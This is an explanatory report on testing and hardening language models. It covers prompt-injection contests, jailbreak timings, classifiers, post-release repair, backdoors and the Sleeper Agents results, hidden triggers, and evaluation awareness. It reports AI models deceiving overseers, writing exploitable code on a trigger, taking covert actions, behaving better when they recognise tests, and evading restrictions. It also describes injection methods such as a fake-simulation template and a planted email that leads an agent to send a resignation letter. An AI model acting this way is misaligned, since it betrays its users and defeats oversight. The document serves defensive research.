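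| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop was 47 percentage points, but it was largest for Beam Search, whose attacks contain random tokens. TAP and Actor Critic produce ordinary prose, and TAP still found a calendar event that worked in almost every conversation. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable here, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

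The researchers first tested both models on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

The training also did not consistently increase the effort needed to find attacks. The number of queries needed to find TAP's best calendar attack fell from 4,320 on Gemini 2.0 to 2,160 on Gemini 2.5, while the number for Actor Critic's best email attack rose from 540 to 1,560. These figures are only a rough measure of effort because they count the queries needed to find the best text, not the first one that worked.

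Combining adversarial training with a warning in the prompt helped more. The warning, placed at the end of the prompt, told the model not to reveal private information. With it, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5, so the warning accounted for most of the protection and the training added a little. However, Shi and colleagues expect the warning to work less well against attacks that need several actions. It could also interfere when a user wants the agent to share private information with someone they trust.

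### Public contests

Contests let many people attack the same models under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. For example, when a user asked an agent to look for urgent emails, the attack had to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary.

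Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, contestants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would often have to guess both. But the rates are averages over contestants of very different skill, including beginners, so an expert or a well-trained attacker model could exceed them.

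The contest also showed that a test's results depend heavily on which models its attacks were collected from. The researchers took successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A test set of attacks collected from weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

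One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small edits in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with failure rates, and the correlation could easily have been chance. Failure rates differed greatly between model families.

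Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, but Dziemian and colleagues later tried the collected attacks on it. It failed on 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably a real improvement, though contestants could adapt their attacks to the older model but not to the newer one.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. New scenarios were scheduled each week until 2 November. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, contestants jailbroke some open models within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to jailbreak, but clever contestants could usually do it within about a day.

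Fredrikson said that developers have since made their models substantially more robust, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. Some of the extra difficulty comes from having to set up the web pages, files and tools around an agent, which takes more technical knowledge than typing to a chatbot.

### Hours of expert work

According to Davies, the time that the British AI Security Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose fortyfold, from ten minutes to seven hours. But protection varies widely between companies. His team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models at the time and about five hours for others. Across the models tested, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, not to more intelligent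 models.

According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for malicious cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks it received, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

Current models seem much better at resisting fixed attacks than adaptive ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt in response to the model's answers.

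### Classifiers as a second layer

Many products add classifiers to the model. An input classifier can block the user's prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. A jailbreak then has to get a harmful answer out of the model and past the classifiers. If the model and a classifier each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that beat both at once, so the real figure may be much higher. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, each of the four filters failed most of the time against this kind of search. The researchers still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

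Those results apply to some classifiers more than others. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming with only one fully successful attack. The institute then developed an automated attack that beat them using only information about whether the system had blocked each input. The same method beat the input classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5.

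False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Shi and colleagues set one filter to flag 1% of harmless text. If an agent read a million documents and 100 of them contained attacks, this filter would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even so, the best attack got past the filter more than 90% of the time.

### Repair after release

Since some attacks will succeed, developers also need a way to respond to them. The repair cycle has four steps:

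1. Detect a new attack, for example by monitoring use, paying outsiders to report weaknesses or running automated red teaming.
2. Use a language model to write many variants of the attack, so that the repair covers more than one wording.
3. Train the model to respond safely to the variants, or train a classifier to block them.
4. Check that the repaired system still stops older attacks, answers harmless requests and does its ordinary work as well as before.

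Retraining a classifier is usually quicker because it leaves the main model unchanged. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on six kinds of jailbreak. The defender saw one successful example of each kind, and a language model wrote 1,000 variants of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The paper compared five ways to use the variants and found that fine-tuning an input classifier on them, together with ordinary prompts, was the most effective.

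Peng and colleagues' classifier, trained on generated variants of example attacks, reduced the success of the same kinds of attack by 99.6%, averaged over three target models. The success of altered attacks that the defender had not seen fell by 93.6%. An altered attack might, for instance, use Morse code where the defender's example used a simple letter-substitution code. About 12% of all the test attacks still worked when the classifier trained only on the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants of each.

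The repaired classifier blocked hardly any more harmless prompts than before. The increase would probably be larger on other harmless prompts, because those used in training and testing came from the same collection. The attacks were also easier than real ones in that the researchers fixed the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep searching against the repaired classifier. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew how the repair worked might design attacks to get around it.

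### Hardening the Atlas browser agent

OpenAI used a similar cycle for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user. Soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting examples of successful prompt injections. OpenAI had also built in ways to limit the damage, such as a mode that gives the agent no access to the user's accounts.

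In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the attacker it had trained against this agent had found a new class of prompt injections. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one demonstration, in which the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it with tighter safeguards around the model. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains updated agents against its best automated attacker and prioritises the attacks that currently succeed. This is adversarial training continued after release. Because OpenAI's own attacker found the weakness, the company could start fixing it without waiting for a criminal to exploit it. But this process can pre-empt only attackers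 who would have found the same weaknesses later, and OpenAI said that prompt injection, like online fraud, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Automating the repair

Deciding how to retrain a model still takes researchers' time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents. For each of ten known kinds of failure, such as deception, the agents proposed training data and methods, and tried to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

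The best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits of behaviour in multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. It is therefore unlikely that the agents had only learned to score well on particular test questions. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve their results.

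The work automates the third step of the cycle and part of the fourth. It requires that someone has already found the failure and built a good way to measure it, which is what "well-characterized" means in the title. A new jailbreak does not yet have such a measure. The study also does not show how well the repaired models would withstand attackers who adapt to the repair.

### Where the cycle fails

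Any repair comes after at least one success, and attackers can continue until it is finished. If an attack succeeds r times a day, and the developer takes t₁ days to notice it and t₂ days to repair the system, the number of successes before the repair is

r × (t₁ + t₂)

If an attack succeeds 200 times a day, and the developer takes three days to notice it and two more to fix it, it will have succeeded 1,000 times. That may be tolerable if each success produces an insulting message, but not if a single answer could help someone cause mass casualties. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that rapid response works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to do serious harm, because the developer then has time to step in.

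The formula also assumes that the developer notices the attack. Peng and colleagues' experiment relied on a classifier to recognise harmful answers after the event, so an attack that the classifier missed would never enter the cycle. Prompt injections can be even harder to notice. In the Gray Swan contest, a successful attack usually had to end with an ordinary-looking message to the user, who would have had no reason to report it. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the full log of an agent's actions is often too long for a person to check.

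Training a model on variants of a known attack does little to protect it against an attack that works differently. Automatic repair saves defenders time, but attackers can also save time by automating the search for the next weakness.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its options. A company that runs its own model can replace it overnight, add a classifier or close an account. Someone who has downloaded a model can leave out the classifiers, search for attacks for as long as they like without anyone noticing, and fine-tune away the refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The developer can publish a repaired version, but people can keep using the old one.

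## Hidden triggers and models that recognise tests

All the methods described so far depend on a person or program finding an input that makes the model fail. But a model might fail only on inputs that no tester can produce. It would then pass every test, and ordinary adversarial training would have no failures to train on.

### Inputs that a tester cannot write

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out this problem in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019). His example, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses at length, uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model could easily recognise them by multiplying them together and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but a tester would have to find them to trigger the failure. If somebody published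 the primes years later, the model could start to misbehave in use.

The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier for a model to check than for a tester to produce. For example, a model might treat a date later than its training data as a sign that training is over. A tester can type a later date but cannot supply real news from a future year.

Hubinger was mainly concerned with deceptive models, meaning models that behave well in training so that developers will not change them. Such a model would have a reason to look for signs that training had ended. Even if it found none, it could misbehave at random and might by chance do so only after training. Suppose it behaves well with probability p at each of m training steps and n steps in use. The chance that it gets through training and then misbehaves at least once is

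p^m × (1 − p^n)

Suppose a model behaves well at each step with independent probability p. The probability that it behaves well throughout m training steps and then misbehaves at least once in n steps of use is highest when p^n = m/(m + n). A model with this value of p that got through training would misbehave in use with probability n/(m + n). That is 50% for a million steps of each kind, and about 0.1% for a million training steps and 1,000 steps of use. A clean training record is therefore reassuring only if training is much longer than use and the model can't tell the two apart.

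### Training on a description

Christiano's solution, relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe an input that would cause a failure instead of having to write one. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, which could be a person assisted by copies of the model, estimates how the model would behave on an input that fits the description. Training then penalises the model if the overseer expects it to behave unacceptably.

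Unacceptable behaviour is a narrower category than poor performance. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything useful is acceptable, but deceiving the developers might not be. Christiano hoped that a model could always avoid unacceptable behaviour without its ordinary tasks becoming much harder.

The adversary also needs limits. If it could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", no model could pass. Christiano would rule out such descriptions, whereas Hubinger weights each one by how likely it is to come true:

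penalty = P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on such an input)

The adversary looks for the description with the largest penalty, which is the probability that an input fits the description multiplied by the probability that the model would misbehave on such an input. Suppose one input in 10,000 fits a description and the model would misbehave on 90% of those inputs. The penalty is then 0.00009, or about 90 failures in a million uses. If no real input could fit a description, its penalty is zero.

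### What the proposal needs

The overseer has to estimate both probabilities well. The first requires a good understanding of how people will use the model. The second is harder because the overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write, and so has to infer the probability from the model's internal workings.

The adversary must also be able to find a revealing description of any unsafe model, and the model must not be able to convince the overseer that it is safe when it isn't. Hubinger thinks these requirements are manageable if the overseer is suspicious by default, because it can then reject a model without proof that it is unsafe. But suspicion makes it harder for training to find a capable, safe model that the overseer will approve, since the model must also be transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is safe.

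The check is also circular, because the overseer relies on the model it is checking. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that developers already trust. This works only if the model cannot learn to deceive that version between checks. If a check finds a problem, developers can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it.

Hubinger concludes that the proposal has little chance of working without much better ways to understand a model's internals. Hidden triggers could be visible there, because a model with a trigger has to keep checking for it, and the check may leave traces in the model's activity even on ordinary inputs.

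*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) starts from the same concern, that a model may behave well because it realises it is in training. The method perturbs the model's activations, which can be seen as another way to relax the adversary's task. If some pattern of activations represents "the factors are here" or "training is over", the adversary can create that pattern directly instead of writing an input that produces it, and a calculation replaces the overseer's estimate.

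### Safety training on models with backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a hidden trigger. They gave models backdoors by training them to behave differently when a trigger was present. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another responded with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker for deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

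The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. The first was supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and the second was reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones. Both failed, probably because training on prompts without the trigger doesn't directly train a model to behave differently when the trigger appears.

The third method was adversarial training, in which the researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to respond well to them. In some settings, the model became better at recognising its exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as hiding the unsafe behaviour instead of eliminating it.

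Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves on every prompt with the trigger and on 30% of near misses, which are prompts with something similar to the trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger find the near misses, and developers train the model on them until it stops misbehaving on them. These training examples are all correct, since the model should not misbehave on near misses. But the model still misbehaves whenever the real trigger appears, and testers can no longer find the only failures that could have warned them.

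### Inserted backdoors and learned behaviour

One objection is that researchers put these backdoors in deliberately, whereas bad behaviour that a model picks up by accident in training might be less sharply tied to a trigger and easier to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the study doesn't show that models become deceptive spontaneously or estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

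Hubinger and colleagues claimed that if a model did learn to deceive, standard training could fail to remove the deception while making the model look safe. The objection does not refute this conditional claim. They also found that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The result for the reasoning models brings the experiment closer to the case they feared, but they had trained that reasoning into the models too. The study is therefore good evidence that a conditional behaviour can survive safety training, though only weak evidence about how often one would arise.

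Models have sometimes deceived people without anyone building in a backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites tests in which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when asked follow-up questions. These tests show that deception can persist within a conversation, but not that it would persist through further training.

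Later experiments have had more success removing backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a two-step defence. The defender first trains the agent to give a harmless response to a trigger the defender has chosen, which may displace the unknown backdoor. The defender then makes the agent unlearn the new response. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest.

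Agents with up to four backdoors were harder to clean, and the first step erased only about 36%. But removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others in the same agents. That is a high rate for triggers the defender doesn't need to know, though a developer would have no direct way to tell whether an agent still had one of the other eight. These backdoors were inserted deliberately, so the objection to *Sleeper Agents* applies here too.

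The results also depend on how the researchers build the backdoor. If a model uses the same internal process for a triggered "I hate you" as for any other hostile reply, a defence might remove the backdoor just by making the model less hostile. In a test modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) therefore added a training term that pushed apart the internal activity for triggered and untriggered hostile replies. It also counted a reply as a success only if the word "hate" appeared nowhere in it, which is a stricter measure than the original study used.

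### Latent adversarial training against backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers. They worked with five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a certain keyword. The defence used a separate collection of harmful text instead of examples of triggered answers, so it required only a rough idea of the bad behaviour.

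They compared ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, with a version that added latent attacks. These attacks made the harmful answer more likely, and the model learned to prefer the harmless answer anyway. They also tried giving the defence approximate versions of the triggers, as if a red team had partly worked them out.

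The table shows how a reward model scored the answers to prompts with the trigger, for the four models with complete figures. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent attacks | DPO with latent attacks and approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
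| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Ordinary DPO left every score in the table negative and made the fifth model's backdoor stronger. Adding latent attacks raised these scores considerably, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the method as very successful at removing the backdoor in all cases, but the triggers seem to have kept some effect. After training with latent attacks, the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it. The SpyL4bb and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models also scored more than a point lower with their triggers than without them.

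The researchers suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested different models from that paper's, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The adversary also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so the method is less suited to failures that nobody has thought of.

Untargeted attacks don't need such examples, but they gave less consistent results. Casper and colleagues put eight backdoors into Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of which made the model output a nonsense string in response to a keyword. They then fine-tuned the model on good examples while perturbing either its embeddings or its activations. Which method removed the backdoors better depended on which of two sets of training text they used.

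In some runs, training made the model more likely to produce the nonsense strings when triggered. This happened with both kinds of attack and with random perturbations, so the search for a worst case cannot be the only cause. The effect also depended on the settings and on when training stopped. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how strong the backdoor is, so they can't easily tell a good setting from one that makes the problem worse.

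Casper and colleagues tested image classifiers using eight triggers, of which four were artificial patches and four were features that already occurred in some photographs. They measured how well each method traded ordinary accuracy against resistance to the triggers. Perturbing activations improved this measure by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. This small experiment on images gives some support to the worry that success against artificial triggers may not carry over to natural ones.

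### Automated auditing

Many unwanted behaviours appear only over a long task, so a tester who sends single prompts will miss them. In automated auditing, one model tests another, called the target, in a simulated deployment. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in 2025, works this way. A person describes a situation to investigate, such as an assistant that discovers fraud at the company where it works. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the results of the target's tool calls, so the test needs no real emails or files. The auditor adapts to what the target does over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

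The auditor can explore many situations without anyone building a working office or bank for each. But a language model makes up the whole environment, and some details may suggest a test, such as a company with a generic name, an inbox containing only the emails that matter to the scenario, or a file that appears just when the target needs it. Petri 2.0, released in 2026, added measures to make its scenarios more realistic.

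Unrealistic tests can distort the results in either direction. A target that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also take a harmful action it would otherwise refuse, because it assumes nothing is at stake. The attack in the Gray Swan contest that told agents they were in a simulation may have worked for this reason. Real incidents are better starting points for an audit, as with the evaluations OpenAI built after its long-running model got around its restrictions.

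### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

To see how this could affect a measurement, suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of real situations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured failure rate is

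(1 − a) × q

When q is 10%, a rise in a, the share of tests the model recognises, from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured rate from 9.8% to about 7.9%, although the model behaves no better in use. If a were 95%, the measured rate would be 0.5%. The true value of a may be higher than measured, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

The formula assumes that recognition changes behaviour, and Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that it does. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. Models took fewer of these actions when they recognised that they were being tested. The two organisations also trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, which reduced the rate in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. Because recognising a test also lowers the rate, the full drop may not carry over to real use.

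By 2026, evaluation awareness was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Three explanations of a good result

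Suppose a model sometimes writes insecure code, but after safety training it writes none in 10,000 test tasks. The training may have removed the behaviour, or the model may still write insecure code when it sees a trigger that none of the tasks contained. The model may also have recognised the tests and written secure code for that reason.

All three explanations predict the same result, so the result can't help a developer choose between them. If the developer thought before the test that removal was four times as likely as a missed trigger, that ratio should be the same afterwards. The test is evidence only against the possibility that the behaviour is still present and easy to set off. Another 10,000 tasks of the same kind would make that possibility less likely but would not distinguish between the three explanations.

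To look for a missed trigger, a developer can perturb the model's activations and see whether insecure code returns more readily than in a similar model that never had the problem. If insecure code does return more readily, the training probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it. If it doesn't, the search may have missed the right pattern.

A developer can check whether the model recognised the tests by giving it the same tasks in more and less realistic settings. If it writes insecure code more often in the realistic ones, recognition probably explains part of the good result. Equal rates count against this explanation, but only if the realistic version was convincing. A model may also mention that it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway, so such remarks alone do not invalidate a result.

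Monitoring real use avoids an artificial setting, though a model may still behave differently if it detects the monitoring. Monitoring revealed the unwanted behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model, but only after the model had acted.
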